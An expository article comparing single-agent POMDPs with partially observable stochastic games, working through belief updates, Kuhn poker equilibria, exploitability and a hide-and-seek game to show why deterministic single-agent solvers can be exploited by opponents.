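# Why methods for single-agent partially observable problems fail in partially observable games

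## Decision problems with one player and games with several

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of one agent that acts step by step in an environment it cannot fully observe. A standard example is a robot that has lost its place in a corridor. A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) models several such agents in the same environment, each with its own observations and goals. Examples include poker and a driver pulling out into traffic while guessing what the other drivers will do.

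Roboticists widely use POMDPs, while game theorists have mostly used a different model of hidden information, which dates from 1953. The two groups have different words for much the same things, and Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) complain in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that results seldom pass between them. Formally, a POMDP is a POSG with a single player, but methods that work for one agent often fail in games with several. Explaining why requires definitions from both groups.

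### One agent with an incomplete view

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define a POMDP by six ingredients:

- a set $S$ of states, the possible situations of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$, the number the agent collects for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set $\Omega$ of observations;
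- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. If the agent can see the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent can look up an action for each state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), different states can look the same. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks alike, which Kaelbling and her co-authors call "hardly a promising approach". The agent therefore needs a memory. Its *history* is everything it has done and observed so far, and a *policy* is a rule that turns histories into actions.

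Histories grow with every step, but a single agent can compress them. Its *belief* $b$ is the probability distribution over hidden states given its history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

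Kaelbling and her co-authors work through a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. The agent can go east or west; the move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries it the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops it. Suppose the agent starts with probability one third on each cell other than the goal, goes east, and does not see the goal. It can be in cell 1 only if a move from cell 1 or cell 2 went wrong, which has probability (0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.067. Cells 2 and 4 get 0.3 each. The other third was on the goal cell, which the observation rules out. Dividing by the remaining 0.667 gives a new belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now probably at the east end, so it has good reason to turn round.

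Once a single agent has computed its belief correctly, nothing else in its history would help it predict the state or earn more reward. One can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully visible decision problem, the "belief MDP", in which an action earns the average reward $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with correct updating, is optimal for the original POMDP. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls computing such a policy exactly "wildly intractable" in general, and practical solvers approximate it. The difficulty is one of computing power, though, since the problem has a definite answer and every quantity in the belief update comes from the model and the previous belief.

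### Several agents in one world

A POSG keeps the states and adds players. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) uses a definition in which each player $i$ has its own set of actions, set of observations and reward function $r^i(s,a)$. Here $a$ is now a *joint action*, one action from every player. The probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ of the next state and the probability $\mathcal{Z}^i(o^i \mid s,a,s')$ of what player $i$ observes both depend on the joint action. The remaining parts of the definition are a starting distribution over states, a number of time steps and a discount factor.

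In each round of play, as Murphy describes it, every player chooses an action based on its own history. The world then moves to a new state, and each player receives its own observation and reward and extends its history. No player sees another's history, and whether it sees the others' actions depends on the observation probabilities. A player may not know its own reward either. Kovařík and his co-authors give the example of a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside.

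An important difference between games is how the players' reward functions relate. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-payoff* game, all players receive the same reward, as when several robots explore a building together. The partially observable form of a common-payoff game is called a decentralised POMDP. Games between these two extremes are called *general-sum*. Most traffic is general-sum, since drivers compete for the same gap but all prefer not to crash. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) was an early attempt to solve partially observable games by combining the dynamic programming used for POMDPs with a technique from game theory, eliminating strategies that some alternative always matches or beats.

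### From a game to a tree

Game theorists usually write such a game as a tree, which they call an *extensive-form game*. Kuhn poker, a toy game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised, is small enough to describe in full. The deck has three cards: Jack, Queen and King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and nobody sees the third card. Player 1 either checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check or bet one chip. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. A player facing a bet either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by adding one chip, and then the higher card wins.

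The tree starts with a *chance node*, the deal, which has six possible outcomes. Each deal leads to four decision points and five endings, so the tree has 24 decision points and 30 endings. For instance, if player 1 holds the Jack and player 2 the Queen, player 1 loses one chip if both players check, and two if player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 1 calls.

So far the tree describes a game in which every player sees everything. Hidden information is represented by *information sets*, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, given its history. If player 1 has the Jack, it cannot tell whether the opponent has the Queen or the King, so those two positions form one information set, and player 1 must follow the same rule in both. The 24 decision points of Kuhn poker fall into 12 such pairs, six for each player. Full-size poker works the same way with larger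 groups. *Student of Games*, a paper on a program that plays both chess and poker, explains that the positions in one set differ only in the private cards dealt to the opponent.

Any POSG can be turned into a tree of this kind by *unrolling* it in time. A POSG may return to the same state many times, but the tree has a separate node for each full sequence of play that leads there. Players in a POSG also act at the same time, while in a tree one player moves at a time. Kovařík and his co-authors therefore have the players choose one after another, with no observation or reward in between, so that later players learn nothing about the earlier choices. A chance node then draws the next state and gives the players their observations and rewards. Finally, the nodes at which a player has the same history form an information set. The players have the same information in the tree as in the POSG,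 and the same choices lead to the same results.

Kovařík and his co-authors prove that this works in both directions. Unrolling any POSG gives a *timeable* tree with *perfect recall*, and every such tree comes from some POSG. Perfect recall means that a player never forgets what it did or observed. Trees unrolled from a POSG have it because their information sets are built from complete histories. A tree is timeable if every node can be given a clock time, later than that of the node before it, such that all nodes in one information set share the same time. A tree breaks this condition if, for example, two players each move once, the order varies, and neither can tell who went first. Kovařík and his co-authors also argue that no game played in the real world against people violates either condition.

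The correspondence loses information, though, because the classical tree records what a player knows only when that player moves. Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, compare this, read literally, to a player who enters the room for each turn, hears from a referee what has happened, acts and leaves. Different games can therefore have the same classical tree, and one cannot tell from that tree which facts all the players saw in public. For this reason Kovařík and his co-authors prefer a version of the POSG that splits each observation into a public and a private part. Becker and Sunberg make the more practical objection that, although one can write any POSG as a tree by treating all uncertainty as chance moves, doing so is very inconvenient for a robot moving through continuous space.

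### Three kinds of policy

A policy in a game has to prescribe something for every information set. Take player 2 in Kuhn poker, facing a bet. A *deterministic policy* picks one action for each history (game theorists say "pure strategy"):

- With the Jack, fold.
- With the Queen, fold.
- With the King, call.

A *behavioural policy* gives a probability distribution over actions at each history, and the player draws from it on arriving there:

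- With the Jack, fold.
- With the Queen, toss a coin: heads fold, tails call.
- With the King, call.

A *mixed policy* is a single random draw of a deterministic policy before play begins, which the player then follows throughout:

- Before the deal, toss a coin.
- Heads: fold with the Jack or the Queen, call with the King.
- Tails: fold with the Jack, call with the Queen or the King.

The last two examples lead to the same play, so the opponent cannot tell them apart. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for any player with perfect recall, behavioural and mixed policies can do the same things. Bonanno (2015), in the open-access textbook *Game Theory*, states that, whatever the other players do, for every mixed policy there is a behavioural policy that gives the same probability to every ending of the game. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) adds the converse, that for every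 behavioural policy there is an equivalent mixed one.

A player can turn a behavioural policy into an equivalent mixed policy by making its random choices for every information set in advance and writing down the results. To turn a mixed policy into a behavioural one, the player works out conditional probabilities. Suppose player 1 has drawn the Queen and follows a mixed policy that bets with probability 1/2, checks and then calls any bet with probability 1/3, and checks and then folds to any bet with probability 1/6. The equivalent behavioural policy also bets with probability 1/2. If player 1 has checked and now faces a bet, it must be following one of the two checking plans, which have a total probability of 1/2. The behavioural policy therefore calls with probability (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.

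This calculation relies on player 1 remembering that it checked. Bonanno shows with a one-player example that the theorem fails without perfect recall. To see why in a simple case, suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses left or right again. With a mixed policy, the player can toss one coin beforehand and go left twice or right twice, so the two choices always match and each side comes up half the time. No behavioural policy can do this. If the player goes left with probability $p$ the first time and, independently, $q$ the second, the choices differ with probability $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, which is zero only when the player always goes left or always goes right.

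Players in a POSG have perfect recall by definition, as long as their policies can use the whole history. A program that discards part of its history to save memory is no longer guaranteed perfect recall. The theorem makes policies easier to compute. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, and so $2^6 = 64$ deterministic policies. A mixed policy needs a probability for each of the 64, while a behavioural policy needs only six numbers.

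### What counts as a good policy

In a POMDP, the agent's policy is the only choice that affects the expected total reward. This expected reward is the policy's value, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same value, so a solver can return any of them.

In a game, player $i$'s expected total reward $U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ depends on its own policy $\pi^i$ and the other players' policies, $\pi^{-i}$. For example, a poker policy that bets on every hand does well against a timid opponent but badly against one who calls. Which policy is better therefore depends on the opponents, and since the players choose simultaneously and have different rewards, there is in general no single quantity to maximise. Becker and Sunberg conclude that an optimum does not always have a clear meaning in a POSG. A POSG therefore needs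 a *solution concept*, a separate definition of what counts as a solution.

The usual one starts from the *best response*, a policy that earns the most against given, fixed policies of the other players. With those policies fixed, the other players become part of the surroundings, and the search for a best response is a problem for one agent again. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the others:

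$$U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge U^i(\tilde{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \tilde{\pi}^i$$

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined when one set of strategies "counters" another and called a set that counters itself an equilibrium point. He proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium point if players may use mixed strategies.

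Equilibrium is a weaker condition than optimality because it requires only that no player can gain by changing policy alone. In Murphy's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both accuse each other. Mutual accusation is still the only equilibrium, because each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by accusing, whatever the other does. Other games have several equilibria that suit different players. In Murphy's version of the "battle of the sexes", a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers opera and the other football. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 for the partner who prefers that event and 1 for the other. If each partner follows the equilibrium they prefer, they spend the evening apart and both get 0.

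Two-player zero-sum games are better behaved. Nash noted that all their equilibria give the players the same expected results, and this makes it possible to measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. The measure is *exploitability*. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's expected reward, which is also player 2's expected loss. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}, \qquad B_1 = \max_{\sigma} J(\sigma,\pi_2), \qquad B_2 = \max_{\tau}\big(-J(\pi_1,\tau)\big)$$

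Here $\sigma$ ranges over all policies of player 1 and $\tau$ over all policies of player 2. $B_1$ is what a best responder in player 1's seat earns against $\pi_2$, and $B_2$ is what a best responder in player 2's seat earns against $\pi_1$; the minus sign is there because player 2 gains what player 1 loses. If $B_1$ is 0.3 chips a hand and $B_2$ is 0.1, the exploitability is their average, 0.2 chips a hand. Many games favour one seat, and averaging cancels that advantage because it raises one term by as much as it lowers the other. The exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some researchers instead report NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response; in a two-player zero-sum game it is twice the exploitability.

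Exploitability measures how much a policy loses in the worst case, against an opponent who knows the policy and plays the best response to it. It does not measure how much the policy would win from a weak opponent. A Nash equilibrium policy may well win less from a beginner than a policy designed to exploit that beginner's mistakes. But the policy designed for the beginner usually has weaknesses of its own, which an opponent who adapts can find.

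A POMDP solver computes beliefs from a fixed model of the world and returns a single policy. That policy can always be deterministic, because every POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy. In a game, the model does not include the other players' policies, which can change in response to the policy the solver returns.

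## Two small games in which every deterministic policy can be exploited

A solver that ignores the other player's reactions can fail even when the only hidden fact is which of two places holds an object. In the first game below, every deterministic policy for the player who hides the object can be exploited, but the player who looks for it has a deterministic policy that cannot be exploited. In the second game, Kuhn poker, neither player has such a policy.

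### A hider, a seeker and a faulty sensor

In the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and a person can listen for growls, which give noisy information, before opening one. In the version in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016), the tiger is placed at random every time, with equal probability for each door. The person can rely on that probability because nobody has a reason to change it.

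Now let an opponent do the placing. A hider puts an object on the left with probability $p$ and on the right otherwise. A seeker gets one reading from a sensor, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.8 wherever the object is. The seeker then guesses a side, and a correct guess earns 1 from the hider. The seeker has four deterministic policies, with these expected earnings:

| Seeker's policy | Object on the left | Object on the right | Hider uses $p$ |
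|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess left | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Always guess right | 0 | 1 | $1-p$ |
| Follow the sensor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contradict the sensor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A seeker who follows the sensor earns 0.8 whatever the hider does. If the hider tosses a fair coin, the seeker cannot earn more than 0.8, because the entries in the last column are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and choosing randomly among the four policies cannot beat the best of them. So the *value* of the game, the seeker's expected reward at any equilibrium, is 0.8.

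The coin does not have to be fair. A best-responding seeker earns the largest of $p$, $1-p$ and 0.8, which is 0.8 as long as $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Any $p$ in that range forms an equilibrium with a seeker who follows the sensor. Outside that range, the seeker does better by ignoring the sensor, and earns 1 against a hider who always picks the same side.

Games of this kind date back to von Neumann in 1953, according to *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023). In the basic form, which has no sensor, both players generally have to randomise (*Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route*, 2026). Here the seeker doesn't have to, because the sensor's errors are equally likely on both sides and the hider can't exploit them.

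The seeker's belief is less secure than its policy. After the reading "left", Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{left} \mid \text{reading "left"}) = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

| Hider's $p$ | Belief in left after "left" | Belief in left after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

The sensor is the same in all three rows, but the belief changes because it depends on the hider's policy, which the rules of the game do not specify. Assuming that the hider plays an equilibrium does not determine the belief, because all three rows are equilibria.

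### What a single-agent solver returns

To use a POMDP solver as the hider, a programmer has to specify how the seeker behaves. Suppose the programmer correctly specifies that the seeker follows the sensor. Hiding on either side then loses 0.8 on average, so both actions and every random mixture of them are optimal. A solver that outputs deterministic policies may return either side.

The solver's policy is optimal against that seeker. But a seeker who notices that the object is always on the left can ignore the sensor and find it every time. This raises the hider's loss from 0.8 to 1, while a hider with $p = 0.5$ would still lose only 0.8. The two policies have the same value in the POMDP, so solving it does not favor the safe one.

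Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of tie. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) observes that every policy is optimal against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often. But any deterministic policy has a worst-case payoff of −1, a certain loss, while choosing uniformly at random has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.

The seeker can also be exploited, even when its optimal policy involves no tie. Suppose the programmer has watched the hider choose left nine times in ten and sets $p$ to 0.9. After the reading "right", the belief in left is $0.18/(0.18 + 0.08)$, or about 0.69, so the optimal POMDP policy guesses left whatever the sensor reads. This policy earns 0.9 on average while the hider keeps choosing left nine times in ten, but nothing once the hider switches to always choosing right. Following the sensor would earn 0.8 on average whatever the hider does,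 so the seeker has given up that guarantee for an extra 0.1. *Hide-and-Seek with Directional Sensing* (2011) contains a larger example, in which a seeker uses a few sensors to look for an object along a short path. A hider who learns that the seeker is using the paper's heuristic search procedure can choose fixed locations that make the search very long.

### Solving Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and holds one of three cards, and the only bet is one more chip. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved the game completely by first removing choices that gain nothing against an opponent who avoids obvious mistakes:

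- A player with the king never folds, and a player with the jack never calls.
- Player 2 bets with the king after a check.
- Player 1 checks with the queen. A bet would only get a call from the king, while a check may tempt a jack to bluff.
- Player 2 also checks with the queen after a check, since a jack would fold to a bet and a king would call.

Player 1 still has three decisions: whether to bet with the jack, whether to call with the queen after checking, and whether to bet with the king. Player 2 has two: whether to bluff (bet with the jack after a check) and whether to call a bet with the queen.

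There are six equally likely deals, two for each card player 1 can hold. For each card, the table gives player 1's total winnings over the two deals.

| Player 1's card and plan | Total over two deals |
|---|---|
| Jack: bet | −4 if player 2's queen calls, −1 if it folds |
| Jack: check, then fold to a bet | −2 |
| Queen: check, then fold to a bet | −2 if player 2's jack bluffs, 0 if not |
| Queen: check, then call a bet | 0 if player 2's jack bluffs, −1 if not |
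| King: bet | 3 if player 2's queen calls, 2 if it folds |
| King: check, then call a bet | 3 if player 2's jack bluffs, 2 if not |

In the first line, for instance, a player who bets with the jack loses two chips to an opponent holding the king, who always calls. Against an opponent holding the queen, the player loses two chips if the opponent calls and wins one if the opponent folds.

Let player 2 bluff with probability $x$ and call with the queen with probability $y$. Player 1's totals become:

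- with the jack, $-1-3y$ for betting and $-2$ for checking;
- with the queen, $-2x$ for folding and $x-1$ for calling;
- with the king, $2+y$ for betting and $2+x$ for checking.

The two jack totals are equal when $y = 1/3$, and the two queen totals when $x = 1/3$. The king totals are then equal as well. Player 1 now gets the same result whatever it does at its three decisions:

$$-2 - \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{7}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3} \text{ over six deals, or } -\tfrac{1}{18} \text{ per hand}$$

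So player 2 can hold player 1 to −1/18. This is the value of the game if player 1 also has a policy that guarantees losing no more than 1/18 on average. Player 1 can do this by never betting first and calling with the queen one time in three. The jack then contributes −2, the queen $\tfrac{2}{3}(-2x) + \tfrac{1}{3}(x-1) = -x-\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the king $2+x$. The $x$ terms cancel and $y$ does not appear, so the total is again −1/3.

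Player 2 has no other equilibrium policy, because player 1 can make a total of more than −1/3 against any other policy. If $y$ is below 1/3, player 1 can make at least $2/3 - 3y$ by betting with the jack. If $y$ is above 1/3, player 1 can make at least $y - 2/3$ by betting with the king. If $y$ is exactly 1/3, player 1 can make $1/3 - 2x$ by folding the queen when $x$ is below 1/3, and $2x - 1$ by calling with it when $x$ is above 1/3.

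Player 1, by contrast, has a range of equilibrium policies. It can bet with the king with any probability $\gamma$, provided it bets with the jack with probability $\gamma/3$ and calls with the queen with probability $1/3 + \gamma/3$. Kuhn first found these solutions as twelve basic mixed policies and all their combinations. When he rewrote them as behavioural policies, they reduced to this one-parameter family.

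### The best deterministic policy in each seat

Once the useless choices are gone, player 2 has only four deterministic policies. Player 1 has a profitable reply to each:

| Player 2 bluffs with the jack? | Player 2 calls with the queen? | Player 1's best reply | Player 1's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | bet the jack, fold the queen, play the king either way | +1 |
| never | always | check the jack, fold the queen, bet the king | +1 |
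| always | always | check the jack, call with the queen, play the king either way | +1 |
| always | never | bet the jack, call with the queen, check the king | +2 |

Even the best of these policies concedes a total of 1, so the most player 2 can guarantee without randomising is −1/6 per hand.

Player 1 has eight deterministic policies, and none guarantees more than an average of −1/6 per deal. Suppose player 1 checks with every card and folds the queen to a bet. Player 2 can respond by always bluffing, and player 1's results with the jack, queen and king then add up to −2 − 2 + 3 = −1 over the six deals. If player 1 calls with the queen instead, player 2 can stop bluffing, and the total is −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. Checking the jack, calling with the queen and betting the king has the same worst case. The other five policies can lose 2 or 3 over the six deals. Restoring the choices that Kuhn removed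 would not help either player, because for each one, some alternative does at least as well whatever the opponent does.

In 900 hands between equilibrium players, player 1 loses 50 chips on average. If player 1 instead uses its best deterministic policy against a best responder, it loses 150 on average. If player 2 uses its best deterministic policy against a best responder, it also loses 150, instead of winning 50. Any pair of deterministic policies therefore has an exploitability of at least 1/6 of a chip per hand.

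Ties cause more damage here than in the hiding game. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) notes that poker against an opponent with a fixed policy is a POMDP. Suppose the opponent is player 2 at equilibrium, with $x = y = 1/3$. All eight of player 1's policies then earn −1/18, and a solver may return any of them. One is to bet with the jack, fold the queen and bet with the king. If player 2 starts to bluff and call every time, this policy totals −4 − 2 + 3 = −3 over the six possible deals, an average loss of half a chip per hand.

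An obvious repair is to break ties at random. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis did this in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, in experiments on an eight-card poker game, by giving equal probability to actions that their POMDP solver rated equally good. In the hiding game this rule would give $p = 0.5$, which is safe. In Kuhn poker, player 1 would toss a fair coin at each of its three decisions, making the total $-y$. A player 2 who always calls with the queen reduces this to −1, or −1/6 per hand, so the coin tosses guarantee no more than the best deterministic policy does. To be safe, player 1 needs particular probabilities, which depend on what the opponent could gain by changing its play, but the POMDP holds that play fixed.

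### Why equilibrium players bluff

In Kuhn poker the jack is the lowest card, so a bet with it is a bluff that can win only if the other player folds. Bluffing here follows from the arithmetic of the game and doesn't depend on nerve or psychology.

Suppose player 2 keeps calling with the queen one time in three but never bluffs. A bet after a check then always means a king, so player 1 can fold every queen to that bet. Player 1's best totals with the jack, queen and king become −2, 0 and 7/3, and player 2 loses 1/18 per hand instead of winning 1/18. If player 2 instead bluffs with every jack, player 1 calls with every queen, and player 2 loses 1/6 per hand.

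At equilibrium, player 2 bluffs at the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for player 1 with the queen. When player 1 has the queen, player 2 is equally likely to have the jack or the king. Player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack with probability $x$, so player 1's belief that a bet is a bluff is $x/(1+x)$. As with the seeker, this belief depends on the opponent's policy. Calling costs one chip and can win the three already in the pot, so it breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. Setting $x/(1+x) = 1/4$ gives $x = 1/3$.

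At equilibrium, when player 2 holds the jack after a check, it loses one chip on average whether it bluffs or not. Bluffing with the jack instead helps player 2 when it holds the king. Because some bets are bluffs, player 1 has to call some of the time with the queen, and player 2 wins more chips from those calls when it has the king. Player 1 can also hide a strong card by checking with the king, which *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) calls a "trap" or "slowplay".

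Bluffing and randomising are different things. In Kuhn poker, player 1 can choose $\gamma = 0$ and never bluff, but must still call at random with the queen. A player can also bluff without randomising. In an early poker model by von Neumann and Morgenstern, the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with middling ones. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, points out that this bluffing is deterministic. The opponent still cannot tell a bluff from a strong hand, because the cards are dealt at random. Norman also shows that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives a solution for that case in which low hands bluff at random.

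### How much depends on the rules

Either example is enough to refute the general claim that an optimal POMDP policy is also safe in a game. Neither shows how common the failure is or how large the resulting loss usually is, and small changes to the rules can eliminate the failure.

Kuhn varied the size of the bet. If the bet is at least twice the ante, both players have deterministic equilibrium policies, even though the cards are still hidden. Player 1 checks with every card and calls only with the king, player 2 bets only with the king, and the value of the game is 0. With an ante of 1 and a bet of 2, for example, player 2 gains nothing on balance by bluffing with the jack. The bluff makes player 1 fold a queen, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, but it loses two extra chips when player 1 has checked a king.

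In the hiding game, how much the hider loses by being predictable depends on the sensor's accuracy $q$. If $q$ is at least 0.5, the value of the game is $q$ and a deterministic hider still concedes 1, so the loss is $1-q$. The loss is 0.5 when the sensor is useless and zero when it is perfect, because a perfect sensor lets the seeker find the object however the hider plays. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) proves a more general result for games in which one player announces its probabilities and the other sees that player's action through continuous noise. The equilibrium payoff always lies between the payoffs with no observation and with perfect observation, which are 0.5 and 1 in the hiding game. Under the paper's conditions, the equilibrium is almost surely unique. The hider in the hiding game has a wide choice of $p$ because the sensor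 has only two readings.

An opponent also has to discover a weakness before exploiting it. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) tested how fast a program playing as player 1 could learn to exploit a fixed player 2 in Kuhn poker. Player 2's possible policies divide into six regions. Within each region, except on the boundaries and at the equilibrium point, a single deterministic policy is the best reply, so the program only had to work out which region its opponent was in. Against one typical opponent, a method that estimated player 2's two probabilities directly needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum. A second method, which learned which of several ready-made policies did best, had not reached that level after 900 hands.

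## Theorems on when a player gains by randomising

Both players in Kuhn poker have to randomise, but neither does if the bet is at least twice the ante. It takes theorems, rather than worked examples like these, to show which kinds of problem ever call for a random policy. Most of these theorems rest on a graph of the reward a player can count on, plotted against the probabilities with which it mixes its options. For a single agent, the graph is a straight line, which is highest at one of its ends. When an opponent can reply, the line bends, and its highest point may lie between the ends.

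### A single agent can always choose a corner

Take a POMDP with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of steps, known as a *finite horizon*. The agent remembers its whole history. The proof that some deterministic policy is optimal takes four steps:

1. The agent can have only finitely many histories, with finitely many actions at each, so one can list all its deterministic policies as $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. Let $V_k$ be the expected total reward of $\pi_k$.
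2. A mixed policy that draws $\pi_k$ with probability $p_k$ earns $p_1V_1 + \dots + p_NV_N$ on average.
3. This is a weighted average of the numbers $V_1, \dots, V_N$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best deterministic policy on the list therefore earns at least as much as the mixed one.
4. By Kuhn's theorem, every behavioural policy of an agent with perfect recall is equivalent to some mixed policy, so it cannot earn more either.

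With three deterministic policies, the possible mixtures form a triangle with one deterministic policy at each corner. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so its graph over the triangle is a flat surface that reaches its maximum at a corner. If two corners tie for the maximum, every mixture along the edge between them is also optimal. A random policy can therefore be optimal in a POMDP, but it can't beat the best deterministic policy.

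Hespanha and Prandini (2001), in *Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains*, also apply the argument one decision at a time, to a player whose opponent follows a fixed policy. At any history, the player's expected future cost is linear in the probabilities of the available actions, so the player loses nothing by always choosing an action with the lowest expected cost. Doing this at every history, from the last step back to the first, produces a deterministic policy. This works even if the opponent randomises, because the randomness in a fixed policy is just another source of chance. The player therefore always has a deterministic best response, even in games where an equilibrium policy cannot be deterministic.

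### An opponent who replies bends the line

Schmid shows the difference with a small game. Two players each choose A or B at the same time, and the table lists what the row player wins from the column player.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | −2 |
| Row plays B | −2 | 4 |

Suppose the row player chooses A with probability $p$. It earns $3p-2$ on average if the column player chooses A, and $4-6p$ if the column player chooses B.

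If the column player always chooses A with some fixed probability $q$, the row player faces a one-agent problem. Its expected payoff is

$$q(3p-2) + (1-q)(4-6p) = (9q-6)\,p + 4 - 6q$$

This is a straight line as a function of $p$. It slopes upwards if $q$ is above 2/3, so the best choice is $p=1$, and downwards if $q$ is below 2/3, so the best choice is $p=0$.

Now suppose that the column player knows $p$ and picks whichever reply is worse for the row player. The row player can then count only on the smaller of the two amounts:

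$$\min(3p-2,\; 4-6p)$$

The guaranteed payoff is −2 at $p=0$ and $p=1$, the two deterministic policies. It rises along the first line to 0 at $p=2/3$, where the two lines cross, and then falls along the second. Randomising with $p=2/3$ therefore guarantees 2 more than either deterministic policy.

More possible replies add more lines, but the minimum of any number of straight lines still consists of straight pieces and never bends upwards. Its peak may be at an end or at a crossing. The row player only has to consider the opponent's deterministic replies, because one of them is always a best response. A game with many steps works the same way, with a probability for each deterministic policy and a linear function for each deterministic reply. A POMDP is the special case with a single linear function, so its graph has no bends.

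### Why every option in the mix is equally good

In Schmid's game, the column player's equilibrium policy also chooses A with probability 2/3. Setting $q=2/3$ in the formula above makes the slope $9q-6$ zero, so the row player earns 0 whatever it does.

In any equilibrium with mixed policies, all the deterministic policies that a player uses with positive probability give that player the same expected payoff against the opponent's policy, and each is a best response by itself. If one gave a lower payoff than another, the player could do better by moving probability from the worse to the better, so the mixed policy would not be a best response.

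The row player must still randomise for the policies to form an equilibrium. If it chooses A every time, it still earns 0 against the column player's equilibrium policy, but the column player can then win 2 by always choosing B, so the new pair of policies is not an equilibrium. The row player's probability of 2/3 does not affect its own payoff at equilibrium, but it is the only value that leaves the column player with no profitable switch.

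Becker and Sunberg argue that no method based on POMDPs can find an equilibrium in a game whose equilibria are all mixed, because every POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy. They extend the argument to interactive POMDPs, in which each agent keeps a model of how the other agents reason. The conclusion is right for any solver that returns a deterministic policy, but it is a little too strong to call finding such an equilibrium "impossible" for all POMDP methods. Once the opponent's equilibrium policy is fixed, the player's equilibrium mixture is an optimal policy of the resulting POMDP, though other policies do equally well, as in the hiding game.

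### Which classes of game reward randomising

The proof for POMDPs covered problems with a fixed number of steps. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) studies two-player zero-sum games that have a finite set of states but can go on forever. Player 1 wants to guarantee the highest possible probability of achieving an objective, such as reaching a particular state, whatever player 2 does. The paper classifies games by what the players see and by whether they move in turn or at the same time. In the table, "everything" includes the state and the other player's past moves.

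| Who sees everything? | Can randomising help when players take turns? | Can it help when they move at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | No | Yes |
| Only one player | Yes | Yes |
| Neither player | Yes | Yes |
| There is only one player (MDP or POMDP) | No | Does not arise |

A "yes" means that randomising helps in at least one game of the class, but many games in those classes have deterministic equilibria. Schmid adds a fourth move, water, to rock-paper-scissors. Water draws against everything, so a player who always chooses it can never lose. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to always choose water, even though they move at the same time. Choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often is just as safe. On the graph, the peak includes a corner.

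The two "no" entries differ slightly in strength. In a POMDP, if any policy is optimal, some deterministic policy is too. In a turn-based game where both players see everything, deterministic policies can get arbitrarily close to the best guarantee, but Chatterjee and colleagues left open whether they can always match an optimal random policy. This gap arises only because play can go on for ever. In a game like chess with a limit on the number of moves, the last player to move sees the position and can pick the best move. The player before can then do the same, and so on back to the start.

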